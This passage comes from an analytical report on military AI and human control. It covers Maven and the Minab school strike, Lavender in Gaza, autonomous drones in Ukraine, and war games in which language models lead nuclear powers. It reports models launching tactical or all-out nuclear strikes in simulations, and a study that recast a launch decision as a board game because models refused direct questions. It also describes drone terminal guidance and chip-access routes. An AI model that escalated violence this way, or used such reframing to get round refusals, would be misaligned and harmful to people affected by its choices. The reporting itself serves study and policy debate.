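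Both explanations can be true. People left the wrong label in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and reviewers may have mistaken this repetition of the old record for fresh evidence. That would be automation bias, which investigators also suspected in the Patriot crews. The evidence for it is still thin because it comes from unnamed sources and the Pentagon has withheld its findings. In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported pressure to publish them. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to wait until after the November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

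Outdated records caused such disasters long before Maven. In 1999, American bombs killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials picked the wrong building and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. So it would be wrong to say that AI caused the strike on Minab. But judging by the missed note, a slower process might have caught the mistake if someone had gone looking.

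American forces had time to check their targets before the first strikes. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes months of American preparation before the war, and the United States chose the day it began, so it was not rushing to respond to an incoming missile. A school is also a fixed site, which can be checked in advance. Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, which 63 people could have finished in one eight-hour day.

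### A formality or a better aim

Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" if people rely on the machine's output. As with the Patriot crews, an officer who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations has little reason to expect that the next recommended target will be a school.

CSIS, by contrast, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Before Maven, analysts had to gather data from separate systems, sometimes on printed sheets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, says that this took up 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis. Software that does the gathering could leave people more time to think. It could also save civilians. If a working link had carried the analyst's note about Minab into the targeting file, somebody might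 have removed the school from the list.

This is a good argument for what the technology could do, but it depends on commanders using the time they save for analysis. Maven's record on accuracy is also mixed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since then, so those figures are a poor guide to the system used in Iran. Recognising objects was not the problem at Minab; even a model that correctly identifies a building needs an accurate record of who is inside.

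Others think the focus on AI is a distraction. Lawfare argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed with or without AI, and that the military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. Abraham also puts part of the blame on people. He told Democracy Now! that whole families in Gaza were killed because of the targeting systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

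### Outside the rules for autonomous weapons

Neither Lavender nor Maven counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's or the ICRC's definition, because a person approves each attack. As a result, a new munition that finds and attacks radars on its own may need the Pentagon's senior review, while a program that nominates thousands of people for attack does not.

One response is that the ordinary laws of war already cover every strike, so no special rule is needed. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* argues that, under existing law, forces act unlawfully if they rely on such tools without sufficient scrutiny and harm civilians as a result. Its *Iran* (2026) applied the same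 reasoning to Minab, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Relying on existing law has a weakness, which is that violations are hard to prove. Outsiders can see the strike and perhaps the order, but not whether the reviewer spent 20 seconds or two hours on it. New rules could require armies to record what each reviewer saw, how long the review took and how often reviewers rejected a name. The rejection rate would be especially useful for judging whether reviewers are catching errors. If 10% of a system's names are wrong, competent reviewers should reject about 100 in every 1,000. If they reject only five, their approval is close to a formality, even if every order is signed.

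Such rules would be hard to draft. Almost any map or spreadsheet supports decisions in war, and if a rule covered only "AI targeting systems", an army could argue that its system was something else, much as the IDF describes its own as a database. A rule covering any software that proposes people or places to attack would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover many harmless tools.

### Software or policy

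In Gaza, policy seems to have weakened control more than software did. If the officers' accounts are accurate, commanders accepted the error rate, waived the checks and set a high tolerance for civilian deaths. Software mattered because it made a list of 37,000 names possible, which made it tempting to approve names in bulk. Control over individual strikes suffered because officers approved attacks on people they knew almost nothing about. The government still controlled the force as a whole, and the source who said that the army knew the likely harm to civilians from each strike was describing deliberate choices.

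There is better evidence about the pace of the Iran campaign than about the quality of human review. Whoever approved the Minab strike could not judge it properly because nobody had checked an old record, after the Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to prevent such harm. Reliance on Maven may have made that failure more likely, but until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the case for blaming the software rests on anonymous accounts.

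## Drones in Ukraine: autonomy as an answer to jamming

In Gaza and Iran, someone approved each strike, however hastily. But Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio links, so the pilot of an attack drone may lose contact with it well before it hits anything. Both sides have responded with software that can finish an attack without a radio link. This software now steers many drones over the last part of their flight, and in a few reported cases it has also chosen the target.

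### How jamming cuts off the pilot

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers and a camera in its nose. The camera sends its picture by radio to a pilot wearing goggles, who sends steering commands back the same way. The drone carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and destroys itself when it hits the target.

A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies the drone and its pilot use, which drowns out their signals. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment by blocking signals within about 200 to 300 metres. The pilot therefore loses contact with the drone near the end of the attack, when steering matters most. Larger jammers cover much wider areas.

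Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that Russian jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about did so in another 3%. Even without jamming, the signal often faded as a drone descended, because hills and buildings blocked it. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, considers jamming the main reason drone technology has developed so quickly on both sides.

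### Cable or software

One solution to jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. The pilot can also land the drone beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. But Jajcay writes that a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. The cable can also snag on obstacles, and it may tangle if the drone circles its target.

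An army can keep a pilot in control despite jamming by connecting the drone by cable, but the cable adds cost and weight and makes the drone less manoeuvrable. Software is often cheaper. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its terminal guidance module costs between $50 and $100.

CSIS describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, one of the most common Ukrainian terminal guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. The pilot then flies the drone by video towards the target area. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then looks for a target, checks it on an enlarged picture and locks on. After that, the software flies the drone, following the target in the camera image at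 speeds of up to 80 kilometres an hour. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a thinner part of a tank's armour.

The pilot therefore decides where to search, what to attack and whether to attack. The software then steers the drone to the target, usually for the last several hundred metres, according to UNITED24 Media. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 12 seconds to hit a target it locks onto from 300 metres away, and 40 seconds from a kilometre away. If jamming has cut the link and a civilian car pulls up beside the target during those seconds, the pilot cannot intervene.

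Terminal guidance reduces the pilot's control over the strike, but the loss is smaller than it sounds, because a pilot whose ordinary drone is jammed has no control over it either. Jajcay describes pilots who expected to lose the signal near the ground, so they pointed the drone at the target and relied on inertia. A drone with terminal guidance is more likely to hit the target a person chose than one relying on inertia. Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC would call such a drone an autonomous weapon, since a person has already selected the target.

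Some of this software is very simple. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone with foam and plywood wings, follows whatever moving shape the operator locked on to. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says the drone's software does not classify the shape as a tank or anything else. An operator who locks on to the wrong vehicle therefore gets no warning from the software.

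Onboard target recognition goes further because the software also finds the target. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, can detect infantry, artillery and tanks from a kilometre away. It can also detect civilian cars and minivans. A pilot can use such a system to help spot targets, but ZIR's maker is working towards drones that fly to an area and find and attack targets there by themselves. The last human decision would then come before anyone had seen the target.

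### How much terminal guidance helps

Several Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that about 10–20% of drone attacks succeed without terminal guidance and 70–80% succeed with it. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of those ranges, 15% and 75%, differ by a factor of five. CSIS also reports that forces often need only one or two drones per target with the software, compared with eight or nine before, which is roughly consistent with those success rates.

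Jajcay's figures suggest a smaller gain. His team hit the intended target in 43% of its sorties, or in 20–30% of its missions counting those it declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Russian jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, so all the hits came from the other 69%, a success rate of 62%. If terminal guidance had saved every jammed drone, and those drones had then hit as often as the others, the team's overall rate would have been 62% instead of 43%, about one and a half times as high.

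The real gain could be larger, because the software also makes up for poor flying and for signals lost behind buildings. It would not fix the warheads that failed to explode in about one sortie in ten. Neither source is a controlled test. CSIS relied on interviews, some of them with companies that sell the technology, while Jajcay's team mostly attacked targets that another weapon had already hit. The two sources are easiest to reconcile if inexperienced pilots benefit most. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30–50% of attacks without help.

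### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield (*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

Terminal guidance then spread quickly. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that Ukrainian forces adopted it on a large scale for FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range winged drones in 2026. Since spring 2026, the winged drones, including the Swift Beat Hornet, have attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. CSIS found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions, and it cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September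 2025.

There is much less evidence that drones choose their own targets. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the drone maker The Fourth Law, claims that Ukraine could have thousands of fully automated interceptor drones by the end of 2026. Yuriy Myronenko, the deputy defence minister, says that such interceptors do not exist yet, though some devices have part of the technology. RBC-Ukraine reports that an operator still confirms the target for the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor that Ukraine unveiled in June 2026.

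Ukraine officially says it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that rule would ban the terminal guidance Ukrainian forces use every day, so it presumably applies to the choice of target.

According to the same article, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this, but Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July 2026, has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

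The strongest Russian case of autonomy before mid-2026 was the V2U, a small attack drone that CSIS considers likely to be fully autonomous. Its onboard computer runs image-recognition software that can identify vehicles, infrastructure and people. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS attributes this decision to the drones. But V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have redirected them. Only those intercepted that October and November had no means of communication, which makes them better evidence of autonomy than the May attack.

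Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* also lists the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026 as a drone that finds and strikes targets on its own. The unveiling shows that Russia wants to field such a drone, but it is weak evidence of how the Geran-4 behaves in combat.

### From Libya to Zaporizhzhia

For years the standard example of a drone that might have attacked people on its own was the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, although a UN panel's 2021 report did not establish that it had. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, write that the Kargu-2 can identify individual people by facial recognition and that it was deployed on Libyan battlefields. Neither fact shows that it attacked anyone without an operator. They also warn that governments and manufacturers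 are often vague about whether autonomous modes have been used in combat.

There is better evidence from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators. They said about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each contained a small Nvidia computer.

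The software is the most important evidence, because a drone without an antenna might simply fly to fixed coordinates, as some missiles do. It was not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code listing the kinds of target it could recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picked out an object such as a propane tank. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of its code comes only from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

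If they are right, people still made the most important decision, to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. The drone might even count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, on the grounds that the operator had selected the petrol station and left only the point of impact to software. It was autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because a match between the camera image and a type of object triggered the strike.

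The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). It had no antenna, so no operator could decide whether to call off the attack. An operator with a video link might have seen people nearby and turned the drone away, or might have attacked anyway.

Proof may be harder to obtain next time. Katola (2026) stresses in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the recognition code was readable. Ukrainian developers already encrypt theirs to stop Russia from copying it, and Russian developers could do the same. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video. An investigator would then have a burnt computer and no record of whether a person or the software selected the target.

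The computer also suggests that access to this kind of hardware is hard to control. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. It costs a few hundred dollars, and ordinary robots use similar hardware. The American limit on exports of advanced AI chips in 2023 was aimed at chips that train the largest AI models and was too high to cover those that steer a drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues calculate that the limit was 48 times higher than the performance of a comparable Nvidia module.

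### Millions of drones, one pair of eyes

The number of drones is another reason, besides jamming, to do without pilots. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, and Ukrainian forces were using more than 200,000 drones a month. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more.

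A large army could supply enough pilot-hours to fly an output of 4.5 million drones a year, but flying many drones at once is harder. That output is about 12,300 drones a day. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes each in good conditions, so flying 12,300 drones would take roughly 3,100 pilot-hours. An attack by 100 piloted drones within the same 15 minutes needs 100 pilots and 100 clear radio channels, and Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for a single channel.

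Skilled pilots are scarce too. Jajcay describes a basic course of about five weeks, after which graduates still needed more practice. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Faster training puts more pilots in the field, but each still flies one drone at a time. To launch larger attacks with the same number of people, an army has to let one person supervise several drones.

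Suppose each drone flies for 15 minutes, finds one possible target and asks the operator for approval. Suppose also that a proper check takes 30 seconds, though it would probably take longer if the target were partly hidden.

| Drones per operator | Average attention per drone | Total time for 30-second checks | Share of the 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 30 seconds | 3% |
| 10 | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | 33% |
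| 100 | 9 seconds | 50 minutes | 333% |

With ten drones, the operator has enough time in total, but requests can come too close together. If they come at random moments, the chance that no two arrive within 30 seconds of each other is (1 − 9 × 30/900)^10, or about 3%. So the operator will almost certainly have to rush a check or keep a drone waiting, perhaps over enemy troops and with its battery running down.

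With 100 drones, the operator has nine seconds for each, which makes proper checks impossible and is less than half the time that the Israeli officer described spending on each name from Lavender. The army can shorten the checks, let the drones attack unless the operator objects, which puts the human on the loop, or have someone approve a type of target before launch. Jamming favours the last option, because an operator can neither approve nor veto an attack by a drone that has lost its link.

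*Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes Ukrainian forces using small swarms of drones that coordinate automatically under one pilot, with people deciding before the attack whether the drones may kill. A Ukrainian officer said that soldiers choose the target and leave everything else to the drones. RBC-Ukraine reports that one operator of the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor drone, can handle dozens of missions at once. This is less worrying than it would be for attacks on ground targets, because the interceptors pursue other drones in airspace that has had no airliners since 2022. Friendly military aircraft would still be at risk, as they were in the Patriot shootdowns.

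### Does replacing soldiers make war easier to start?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines can make it easier for a government to start or prolong a war, even if no drone ever hits the wrong target. The deaths of a country's own soldiers make a war unpopular, so with fewer deaths the government would face less opposition at home. A powerful state could attack a weak one with few losses of its own. Rivals of similar strength might be quicker to begin small clashes, any of which could escalate.

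The authors assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. On that assumption, better engineering doesn't solve the problem, because more capable machines replace more soldiers and make going to war even easier politically. The authors also expect some defenders to turn to terrorism or assassination, since they could no longer deter an attacker by killing its troops. They recommend that states keep a meaningful human presence on the battlefield and avoid combat units made up entirely of autonomous weapons.

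This would be an unusual way for control over a force to weaken, because the government would be freer to decide when and where to fight, while the public would lose some of its power to stop the government.

The war in Ukraine does not fit this prediction well. Despite the widespread use of drones, the war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Jajcay considers it broadly accurate that drones cause 60–70% of casualties, and commanders cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War* put the share at up to 70–80%. These are estimates by people fighting the war, but both suggest that cheap drones have made the front deadlier for the infantry that both armies still need. The Russian government has also kept fighting despite its losses, so military deaths may restrain some governments much less than assumed.

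Still, the war is a weak test, because Russia invaded in 2022 with a conventional army, before either side had drones in such numbers, so cheap drones cannot explain the decision to start it. Neither army has withdrawn its soldiers from the front. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, but people operated all of them remotely. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) describes Fedorov's project as an effort to replace people on the battlefield, but the project dates only from September 2026.

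Lower casualties make defence easier as well as attack. Ukraine wants an army that relies on machines because it has far fewer people than Russia, and machines help it to keep resisting. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* argues that cheap drones can deter aggression, because a large country is less likely to attack a small one that can defend itself.

The argument is most convincing when a rich state attacks a much weaker one from a distance. Some historical support for this case predates modern AI. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Autonomous weapons could extend that advantage to ground fighting, where attackers have usually had to risk their own troops.

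People still pilot most drones for most of their flight. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. In November, activists campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely rolled out, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists have reason to stress the danger, so their caution is good evidence that such drones are still rare. Because they are rare, nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when it can send an army of them to fight.

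The strong pressure towards such an army will also affect the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command and the armed groups elsewhere that already fly cheap drones. In Ukraine, human control has weakened most over individual strikes. Jamming gave both sides a reason to finish attacks without the pilot, and AI let them do so cheaply. Pilots, manufacturers and outside researchers all describe terminal guidance, so there is little doubt that many pilots can no longer stop an attack in its last seconds. The evidence that drones have chosen their own targets is weaker, resting mainly on wreckage that Ukrainian investigators examined and on one developer's unconfirmed story.

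## Language models in simulated crises and the control of nuclear weapons

In Ukraine, people still decide when and where their armies fight, even when software completes an attack. If both sides in a crisis left more of those decisions to machines, a government could lose control of its whole force as well as single strikes. No two largely automated forces have fought each other, so the evidence for this risk is indirect. Much of it comes from experiments in which language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival countries.

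### The argument about speed

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagine two fleets of autonomous weapons monitoring each other at close range during a crisis. One fleet's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and fires. The other fleet fires back, and the fighting spreads before either government can intervene. Each side can test its own weapons, but the two sides don't train together, so nobody can test how the fleets will interact.

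Horowitz warns in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a government that expects to lose quickly to faster machines has a reason to strike first, or to let its own weapons fire without waiting for approval. He is less certain that this would end badly, because governments also have a strong interest in avoiding weapons that might start a war against their wishes.

People who worry about speed often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment firm's program was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, at a pace tied to the volume of trading. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and regained most of the loss within roughly half an hour. The programs largely worked as intended, and the trouble came from how they interacted.

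War would be more dangerous than this comparison suggests. The fall in futures ended after an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds, but two armies have no exchange to impose a pause. Bargain hunters helped prices recover, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone and gives the country it hits a reason to retaliate.

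War would also be slower, because weapons have to travel. A missile flying at one kilometre per second takes 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. If each side waited for a hit before replying, they could complete about six strikes in ten minutes. A cabinet could not meet in that time, but a commander who already had the authority to order a halt might be able to act. Forces that fired as soon as they detected a launch would exchange strikes faster, until they ran out of missiles. The comparison fits cyberattacks and jamming better, because they reach their targets almost instantly.

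### The first experiments

Experiments with language models can test whether software that made a government's decisions would tend to calm a crisis or make it worse. They do not measure speed, because the models take turns.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each run, one model played all eight countries. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three of 27 possible actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers ran every model ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

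To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2^x − 4. De-escalation scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear attack 60. They added up each country's scores for the day and averaged the totals across the eight countries.

No model significantly lowered its score over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the safety-trained models. In the calm scenario, its average score rose from about 10 to 26, and in some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." In the calm scenario, nuclear attacks made up 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions and about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's.

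The score is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged slightly higher than GPT-4-Base (20.9 against 19.1), although GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear attacks. This can happen because 15 acts of posturing add as much to the score as one nuclear attack.

The models in that experiment are now outdated, and later work showed how much the result depended on the set-up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, from 1 to almost 0, the average escalation score fell by 48%. In a separate test, they left the temperature unchanged and told the model to think through ways to de-escalate before it acted. The score fell by 57%, and nuclear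 attacks, which had already been rare, stopped.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result shows that the technology does not make the escalation seen in the first experiment unavoidable. But if fewer than 50 extra words can greatly reduce a model's escalation, a careless or aggressive instruction might increase it. The countries still escalated somewhat under every treatment, and the experiment did not measure whether those that escalated less achieved their goals. A government that thought caution was making it lose might remove the instruction.

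### Nuclear crisis games in 2026

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

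In 95% of the games, at least one side launched tactical nuclear strikes, which are limited strikes short of all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline fixed the turn on which the losing side would lose for good, but did not give the model less time to think. It therefore tested desperation more than haste, and the result offers only limited support for the argument about speed. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

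The accidents in these games are closer to what Altmann and Sauer fear. Sometimes the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser option that an accident escalated. The games show how little room for error remains once both sides are near the top of the scale, but not how likely accidents are, because the researcher set how often they happened.

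Another experiment used models as advisers and found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, and asked eight models to recommend what a real country should do. They put every question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

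The models were also inconsistent, giving five matching answers to the same crisis question only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. The models chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, but those differences can't explain why answers to the same question varied.

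### Why a game is weak evidence

The clearest reason to distrust these figures is that they differ so much for the same model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both of those experiments and in a third, reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). In the third, a model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians.

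| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action to a real country in a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a long game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a country through a game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the final move against a defenceless opponent | 100% of runs in English |

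These percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Even allowing for that difference, they don't establish how inclined GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons, because its choices depend mostly on the rules of the game, particularly whether it has to win.

Small changes to a prompt can affect how often a model launches as much as the rules of the game do. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Several other models launched nearly every time in any language.

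A system in military use would have its own instructions, classified documents and software tools, and officers would question its answers. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs separate testing because it may behave differently from the basic model. Some models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game. A model may be more ruthless in a game than it would be in a real crisis, as a peaceful person might be at chess.

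This uncertainty does not make the models safe, because a low rate of nuclear use in one experiment is as hard to apply to a real crisis as a high rate in another. The most useful finding is that the models' recommendations are unstable, since every experiment that looked for instability found it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks it once could get that recommendation and would have no way of knowing that the model usually suggests something milder.

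### Comparing models with people

Alarming results from simulated crises mean little without a record of what people did in the same game, and few experiments include human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in the United States who had played four crisis simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. The models picked the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17–33% of the time, and the models did hardly better than that in the second round.

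Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round, and the students' choices were about average in severity. These results only weakly support the idea that models are unusually aggressive. The second round included only 45 decisions, and the human participants were students rather than ministers.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison, between models and national security specialists, in an earlier war game about a crisis between the United States and China. They found that models could be more aggressive than the specialists, and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. That game had no nuclear options and used models that are now old. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers. It is therefore unknown whether today's models are more willing than people to threaten nuclear war.

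### Launching, warning and advising

Almost nobody proposes letting a language model launch nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision, and US senators have drafted a ban on AI making it. AI is more likely to affect nuclear weapons before that point, by helping to detect an attack or suggesting how to respond.

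AI systems that launch nuclear weapons, warn of attacks or recommend responses would leave a leader with different amounts of control. A system that launched weapons by itself would leave the leader none. If a system warns that missiles are coming, the leader can still decide that the warning is wrong, and if it recommends a response, the leader can reject it. The leader keeps formal control in both of these cases, but real control depends on having time and an independent way to check the software.

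The best-known false alarm shows why that check matters. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm, much like the glint in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. Petrov had an independent reason to doubt the computer, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado largely lacked.

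An AI system might have recognised the reflection. But nobody has ever attacked with nuclear missiles, so a model would have no recordings of a real attack to learn from. Engineers would have to train it on simulations and could not be sure how it would treat something unfamiliar. A high confidence score from such a system might also have made Petrov's doubts harder to defend to his superiors.

AI is already part of US plans for military command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces, in which AI would sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same plan. AI could then influence what a president sees before deciding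 whether to launch nuclear weapons, though this does not mean that AI would control the launch.

Advice from software can narrow the options a leader considers, even when the leader still makes the decision. For example, a president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of an attack. Software estimates a 90% chance that the attack is real and lists three possible retaliatory strikes, with the expected casualties for each. The president is free to choose any of them but may never consider waiting for a second radar to confirm the attack, because the software did not list that option.

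Jensen and colleagues found a similar problem with their own questions. In the arms control scenarios, models could only recommend cooperating or refusing, which kept them from proposing a compromise. When the researchers let them reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and every time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

Leaders may also come to approve such advice with little thought, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's lists. Rivera and colleagues warn that this would effectively leave the model in charge.

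As with Maven, AI could instead strengthen human control if the armed forces gave decision-makers the time it saved. It could also look for signs of a false alarm.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

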